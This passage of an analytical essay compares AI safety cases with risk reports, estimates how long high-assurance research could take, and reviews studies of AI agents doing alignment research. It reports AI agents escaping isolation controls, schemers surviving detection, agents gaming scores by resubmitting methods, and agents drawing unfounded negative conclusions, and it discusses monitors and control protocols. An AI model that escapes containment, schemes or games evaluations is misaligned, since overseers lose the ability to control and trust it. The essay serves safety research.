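If each of ten handovers were 99% reliable and failures were independent, the whole chain would be about 90% reliable. The second step needs the kind of science that Teixeira and colleagues say is missing. A 10% chance of failure is a hundred times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example in 2024, and Clymer agrees that 90% isn't enough assurance.

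### Reporting risk instead of arguing for safety

Greenblatt proposes a different goal in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A risk report collects the evidence about a company's current and near-future catastrophic risk. It would cover whether the company followed its own commitments, what incidents it had, what its employees think, and which risks it lacks the evidence to rule out. It needn't estimate the level of risk. People without a financial interest in the company would review the report, comment on anything the company removed before publication, and ideally write the report too.

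Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to make serious safety cases that address the risks he worries about most. He also thinks writing them would distort researchers' judgement, because they would be looking for reasons to call a model safe, and the company probably wouldn't stop if they found none.

The York researchers reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety. They say a safety case done properly collects evidence about risk throughout development. OpenAI's guidelines include one remedy for the bias he describes. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜, someone from another team must write a dissenting report on each safety case, looking for flaws and independently estimating the risk. The training team must then respond. This should help, though the dissenter still works for the company.

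Greenblatt also takes seriously the objection that risk reports give up the burden of proof. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. The developer could truthfully write in a risk report that the tests found no evidence of danger, but in a safety case it would have to explain why a failure rate of up to 1 in 330 is acceptable. Companies also choose which tests to run, so they could keep bad news out of a risk report by not looking for it.

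He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that a focus on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. He also doubts that a poor safety case would alarm people enough to act, whereas evidence of danger might. He still wants companies to say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and thinks they should plausibly include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

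That combination seems better than a report with no conclusion. METR could reject part of Anthropic's Risk Report because the company had claimed that a particular risk was very low. If Anthropic had only listed evidence, METR would have had no claim to test.

### What they disagree about

Some of the disagreements are factual. Researchers don't know whether measured patterns can predict rare failures without a theory that explains them, or how much current safeguards reduce the risk. Clymer and Greenblatt also disagree about whether writing a safety case clarifies researchers' thinking or biases it. Someone could test this by giving several teams the same evidence about a model with a planted flaw, asking half the teams to write a safety case and the other half a risk report, and comparing how many teams in each group report the flaw.

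Other disagreements are smaller than they look, because people mean different kinds of safety case. Clymer says comprehensive cases are possible now, while Teixeira and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody could make one for sufficiently advanced systems. Both could be right, since Clymer's example is misuse of current models. The table uses the rudimentary, release-grade and high-assurance grades to show which kind of safety case each view is about.

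| What to work on first | Kind of safety case in mind | What it assumes about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | High-assurance, for advanced systems | They will wait for slow research, or outsiders will do it |
| Assurance method | Release-grade or better, from design to retirement | They will record and justify decisions throughout development |
| Safeguards and alignment | High-assurance, for more dangerous systems | They will pay for safeguards that work |
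| Writing and publishing | Release-grade, mainly for misuse of current models | They would publish if it cost less or brought more benefit |
| Risk reports | High-assurance, which companies probably won't achieve in time | They will usually continue without a good safety case |

The last column contains the deepest disagreement. Shlegeris says AI safety researchers focus too much on scenarios in which people are willing to accept burdensome safety measures. He suggests that company staff are reluctant to admit how little delay their employers would tolerate, because it would make the companies look reckless. Outsiders worry that discussing less burdensome measures would make it harder to demand more burdensome ones.

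Greenblatt applies the same reasoning to research, and is wary of tests that could support a safety case if they went well but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they went badly. Suppose a test would identify half of all dangerous models, but the company would withdraw only one in five of the models identified. The test would prevent 10% of the harm. A cheap safeguard that the company would certainly adopt would be twice as useful if it cut the harm by 20%. The test would be better only if the company acted on more than 40% of bad results.

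OpenAI's training pauses and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that companies will act on some bad results. thezvi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting confidence in safety to "increasingly set the pace of AI development". Under the guidelines that 卜 describes, any senior leader who reviews a safety case can veto a training run. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate a case should also trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

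These actions weaken Shlegeris's view without refuting it. The pauses lasted weeks at most, except that OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. According to thezvi, Sam Altman described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal one about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. Nobody has yet seen a company stop for months because it couldn't write a safety case while a competitor moved ahead. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and one company's behaviour is weak evidence about the others.

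People also disagree about what companies should do. Greenblatt thinks a company more responsible than its competitors often shouldn't stop alone, because it could use its more powerful models to reduce the risks others create. Someone who accepts this could want excellent safety research without wanting a failed safety case to halt development automatically.

### Research that is worth doing on every view

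Some research is useful whichever diagnosis is right, because a good result would support a safety case and a bad result would be clear evidence of danger. To come first, this research also has to be cheap enough for a company to do without waiting for a regulator.

For example, researchers could test a monitor by planting 300 violations among ordinary agent tasks, without telling the people who run the monitor, and counting how many it misses. If it caught all 300, the developer could claim a miss rate below about 1%. If it missed 30, the miss rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. Basic scientists would gain data to explain, safety engineers would have a tested claim, and people working on safeguards could compare monitors. The people Clymer describes as reluctant to write safety cases could reuse the result, as long as someone repeated the trial for each new model. Even a finding that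 the monitor missed one violation in ten would be the kind of evidence Greenblatt thinks a risk report needs.

Careful investigation of incidents also meets the test. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for experiments to find the cause of serious misalignment, by removing parts of the training process or rerunning the model from chosen points. The company would then publish its conclusions. Anthropic's replays of the Claude break-ins overturned the company's first explanation, which shows how useful such work can be. There is also plenty to investigate. According to Singh, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

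Independent attacks on containment, like those by METR and Redwood Research, are useful for similar reasons, particularly if the testers record how long each escape took. Backtesting forecasts on past models is also useful, since a successful forecast would help a developer argue for safety and a failed one would show that its tests are misleading.

The value of other research depends more on which diagnosis is right. A comparison of GSN and CAE would mainly interest people who think method is the bottleneck. Proofs about debate are most valuable to someone who expects developers to wait for a high-assurance safety case. A funder who shares Greenblatt's view of companies would probably leave both until later.

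## How long the research might take

A theory of generalisation or a proof about debate could take years, so whether to start on either depends partly on how much time developers have. Only a few people have published estimates of how long the research might take. Nearly all the estimates are about high-assurance cases, since companies already write rudimentary ones and Clymer thinks they could now make strong cases about the misuse of current models.

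### Decades, going by other industries

Karnofsky (2024) gives the longest estimate. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, he writes that reaching a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them "could easily take decades". He thinks this would be in line with the history of risk management in other fields.

One of his reasons is that AI has more risks, and vaguer ones, than most technologies. Nuclear regulators study a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core. To assess the risk of AI-assisted weapons to the same standard, a developer would need to know which steps of making a weapon AI can help with, whom it would help, and how much. He doubts that anyone can get well-grounded numbers before the dangerous systems exist, and once they do, the risk may already be serious. The laboratory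 trial by Hong and colleagues has a milder version of this problem because its results describe models from mid-2025.

The research could take more or less time than it did in other industries. Nuclear engineers had few reactor accidents to learn from, whereas AI developers can run thousands of tests in a day. But a reactor design can stay in use for decades, while a new AI model arrives every few months. Karnofsky is also describing broad agreement on the whole range of AI risks, which is more than a developer needs for one safety case about one model.

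He still wants companies to publish imperfect commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. This is a good argument for writing rudimentary safety cases now, but it doesn't mean high-assurance ones will be possible any sooner.

### Unlikely within four years

Greenblatt's estimate is easier to check because it comes with a date and a limit on risk. In January 2025, he put the chance that companies would make high-assurance safety cases below 20% if they build AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work within four years (by about January 2029). His limit on risk was a 0.25% chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the life of the company.

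Greenblatt's argument starts with theft, because a company's monitors and filters are no use once someone else is running a copy of the model. The company would therefore need security that could withstand the highest-priority hacking operations of the most capable states, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 5. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to reach it in four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity. Events since then give little reason to think he was too pessimistic. OpenAI's own agents got past its isolation controls in July 2026, and METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities after OpenAI had tightened them. Containing a model is a different task from keeping out a foreign government, but a company that struggles to contain its own agents probably isn't ready to stop state hackers.

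The next obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt thought that if the model's design, its behaviour in tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable, he might put the probability of scheming at about 3%. He gave perhaps a 15% chance to all three looking that good. Lowering the probability of scheming from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence about 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it isn't.

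A control argument might supply some of that. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 40% chance that control could not feasibly reduce risk tenfold at a cost the company could bear, and a roughly 25% chance that it could not do so fourfold. A tenfold reduction from 3% would leave 0.3%, still just over his limit. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of getting both the favourable evidence and the tenfold reduction is about 9% (0.15 × 0.6), and the company would still have to solve the security problem.

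He also calculated that AI could add about six years of research if companies had one year with systems that triple its speed and another with systems that make it ten times faster, and lost half the benefit to delays and the difficulty of speeding up safety work. But about five of those years would come from the faster systems, which might sabotage the work, so companies would need a safety case for those systems first.

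The last step is whether companies would be willing to stop. A company that couldn't write the case would have to stop for many years, which Greenblatt thought would end its chances of competing. He expected companies to continue even if they thought they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year, but at least some to stop if their leaders thought the risk was above 50%.

These figures are one researcher's judgements, and the result depends heavily on how likely scheming is to begin with. Greenblatt thinks other respected experts might be two to four times more optimistic than he is. Someone four times more optimistic would start from 0.75% instead of 3% and need only a threefold reduction, which looks much more achievable. The estimate also doesn't apply if AI that beats top experts takes longer than four years to build, and researchers disagree widely about how long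 it will take.

### Five years, or a chain of trust

In January 2026, Clymer said he didn't expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction-level threats from dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years. Researchers have little consensus on how to justify the safety of such a system, and he thinks even a consensus might be wrong. They also can't learn by trial and error, because repeated mistakes about a system capable of taking over would be too dangerous.

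Clymer hopes for more than 90% confidence after a couple of years of careful research. This is compatible with Greenblatt's pessimism, because a 10% chance of failure is 40 times Greenblatt's limit. Clymer would reach that confidence through a chain of deference arguments, in which each trusted model builds and vouches for the next. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (Clymer, 2025) describes related plans at length, and the comments under the post contain strong objections to each link in the chain.

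#### The first model has to be honest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such plans, doubted that anyone could train a model to imitate him successfully without it becoming dangerous. Another commenter expected that the first model able to do months of a top researcher's work would already be scheming. Clymer didn't know how hard scheming would be to prevent, and agreed that preventing it is the main problem to solve. The chain therefore still requires people to solve the problem Greenblatt describes, but only for the early, weaker models.

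Since training away the signs of scheming may only hide it, one commenter suggested discarding a model that is caught and training a new one by a different method. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, half of them are schemers, and its detector catches 90% of those. Discarding the 45 it catches would leave 55 models, and 5 of them, about 9%, would still be schemers. If the developer instead kept all 100 and trained the 45 until the detector stopped flagging them, and this stopped only half of them from scheming, about 28% would be schemers. Discarding is better, but a 9% chance that the first model is scheming would use up nearly all of a 10% risk allowance before the first handover.

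#### Good behaviour has to carry over to harder work

Yudkowsky also asked how people could train a model to give good advice about alignment when they can't tell good advice from bad. If judges reward the answers they find convincing, the model will learn to convince them.

Clymer responded by proposing small steps. A model that can do what a top researcher does in three months would build and check one that can do six months of such work, so each model would only have to judge one slightly more capable than itself. Getting from three months to fifty years would take about eight doublings.

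A third commenter objected that several copies working for three months often can't match one researcher working for six, because some work has to happen in sequence. Clymer replied that this version of the plan was probably very inefficient and mainly an illustration. He expected developers instead to train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, with a little human oversight at the end. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because safety research includes judgements that no computer can check. Nobody knows whether a model trained on checkable tasks would also make those judgements well, or be honest about them.

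#### Errors must not build up

Clymer hopes that models will correct small flaws in their successors, so that alignment recovers from them, but he says he doesn't know whether it will. If it doesn't, the risk of failure adds up with each handover. To keep the total risk over eight handovers within Greenblatt's 0.25%, each handover could have at most about a 1 in 3,200 chance of failing.

The developer would also get little warning, because a broken chain could produce the same reports as a sound one. If the third model in the chain were scheming, for example, it would still report that the fourth was safe.

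In the 2025 post, Clymer tried to show only that handing over to AI could be safer than keeping people in charge, which is a weaker claim than a safety case would make. A company that intends to continue anyway might reasonably act on that, but the absolute risk could still be high. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* roughly estimates that if the first handover goes well, the AIs would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over other dangers. The post mostly assumes that the first AIs aren't scheming, and it warns that a rushed handover poses huge risks.

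### Can AI speed up the safety research?

Both Clymer's chain and Greenblatt's six extra years depend on AI doing useful safety research. Two studies from 2026 tested this on different kinds of work and got very different results.

#### Work with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then used the score to decide what to try next, and continued this way for up to 48 hours.

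On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it made no improvement on even one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

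For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These people contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

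The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. It is still good evidence that agents can search cheaply through many methods, at about $4 an hour in model costs compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers were paid.

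They also tried something close to one step of Clymer's chain. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. People designed the score that Sonnet 5 was working towards, so the result doesn't show that a model can judge for itself whether its successor is safe.

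A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of those, the agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

#### Work without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's input data has changed. The agents, also running on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to powerful processors. The original authors reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

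The agents did all the engineering themselves, apart from human fixes to the setup. They debugged their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

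Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the failures weren't specific to one model.

One of the mistakes would be especially dangerous in a safety case. After a few signals failed to detect changes in the data, an agent concluded that no useful signal existed, which the paper's original author called "a huge leap". An agent would be making the same mistake if it tried six ways to detect scheming, found nothing, and reported that the model wasn't scheming.

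#### Which kind of work a safety case needs

Some of the work in a safety case can be checked, such as whether a training method lowers a deception score, but deciding what that score implies about a superhuman model takes judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI could produce convincing but badly misleading safety cases even if it isn't scheming. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes that no person would, such as putting "scheming test" in the name of a file that the model under test can read.

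They also worry about how to combine results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and then reads ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability only falls to about 5%. An AI research programme could produce hundreds of papers that share assumptions nobody has noticed.

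Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that automating this part first would help a lot with the rest. *Automation collapse* argues that the gain is limited if developers validate AI-written alignment methods by testing them, because people will still have to do about as much assurance work as they would for methods written by people.

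The time saved depends on how much of the research AI can do. If AI does a share *s* of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the research takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/10 of the original time. A five-year programme would take about 22 months if *s* is 70%, and more than three and a half years if *s* is 30%. If capabilities research has a larger checkable share, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, AI will speed it up more than safety research. Chen and colleagues share this concern because some failures may appear only after days of autonomous work and so can't be tested in 30 minutes.

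### The dates side by side

The earliest published dates for automating AI research come from AI companies. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

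Outside forecasters expect general AI to take longer. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, reports that experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

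| Published | Source | What the estimate is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Karnofsky | Mature management of AI risks | Could take decades |
| January 2025 | Greenblatt | High-assurance cases for AI that beats top experts | Under 20% likely, if such AI arrives by January 2029 |
| April 2025 | Amodei | A reliable scan of a model's internals | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Clymer | High assurance for dramatically superhuman AI | 2031 at the earliest |
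| May 2026 | Clark | AI that builds its successor without people | 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms most professionals | Median of 2050 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

The AI dates describe different systems, and OpenAI's is a goal that it may miss. An automated researcher needn't be dramatically superhuman, so a gap between two rows doesn't directly measure how late the safety research would be. If OpenAI meets its target, it will be using AI to build more capable AI nearly three years before Clymer expects anyone to be able to give high assurance about the result. If the median expert is right, researchers have more than twenty years, and only Karnofsky's estimate is long enough to clearly risk exceeding that.

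### Would slowing down buy enough time?

Developers could also gain time by building AI more slowly. Amodei, who called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its development, has talked of an "extra year or two". Adding two years to OpenAI's target would move the automated researcher to March 2030, still ten months before Clymer's earliest date for high assurance. The extra time would be about enough for the couple of years of careful research that he thinks could give 90% confidence.

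AI could increase how much safety research gets done in the extra time. If the research needed five more years at human speed and AI could do 70% of it ten times faster, two years would be enough. If AI could do only 30%, two years would be enough for a little over half of the research. The value of a pause therefore depends on how much safety research is work that can be scored, which the two studies of AI researchers leave open.

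The time available for research also depends on which developers stop. Open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a company that stopped alone for two years could expect open-weight models to pass it within the first year. Greenblatt thinks the many years needed for high assurance are realistic only if regulation or coordination stops all the major developers, and he considered strong government action unlikely in the near term. Amodei's proposal also depends on coordination, both within the industry and between countries. Pauses so far have been much shorter. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks.

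A pause is more useful after AI becomes good at research, because each month then produces more safety work. But a developer that waits for better AI researchers has to rely on more capable models, and Greenblatt's objection to his own six extra years applies to them. Redwood Research describes a similar choice for a company with a limited lead over its rivals. The company can use the lead to make the first handover safer or leave it for the AIs to use afterwards, and it probably won't know how much they will need.
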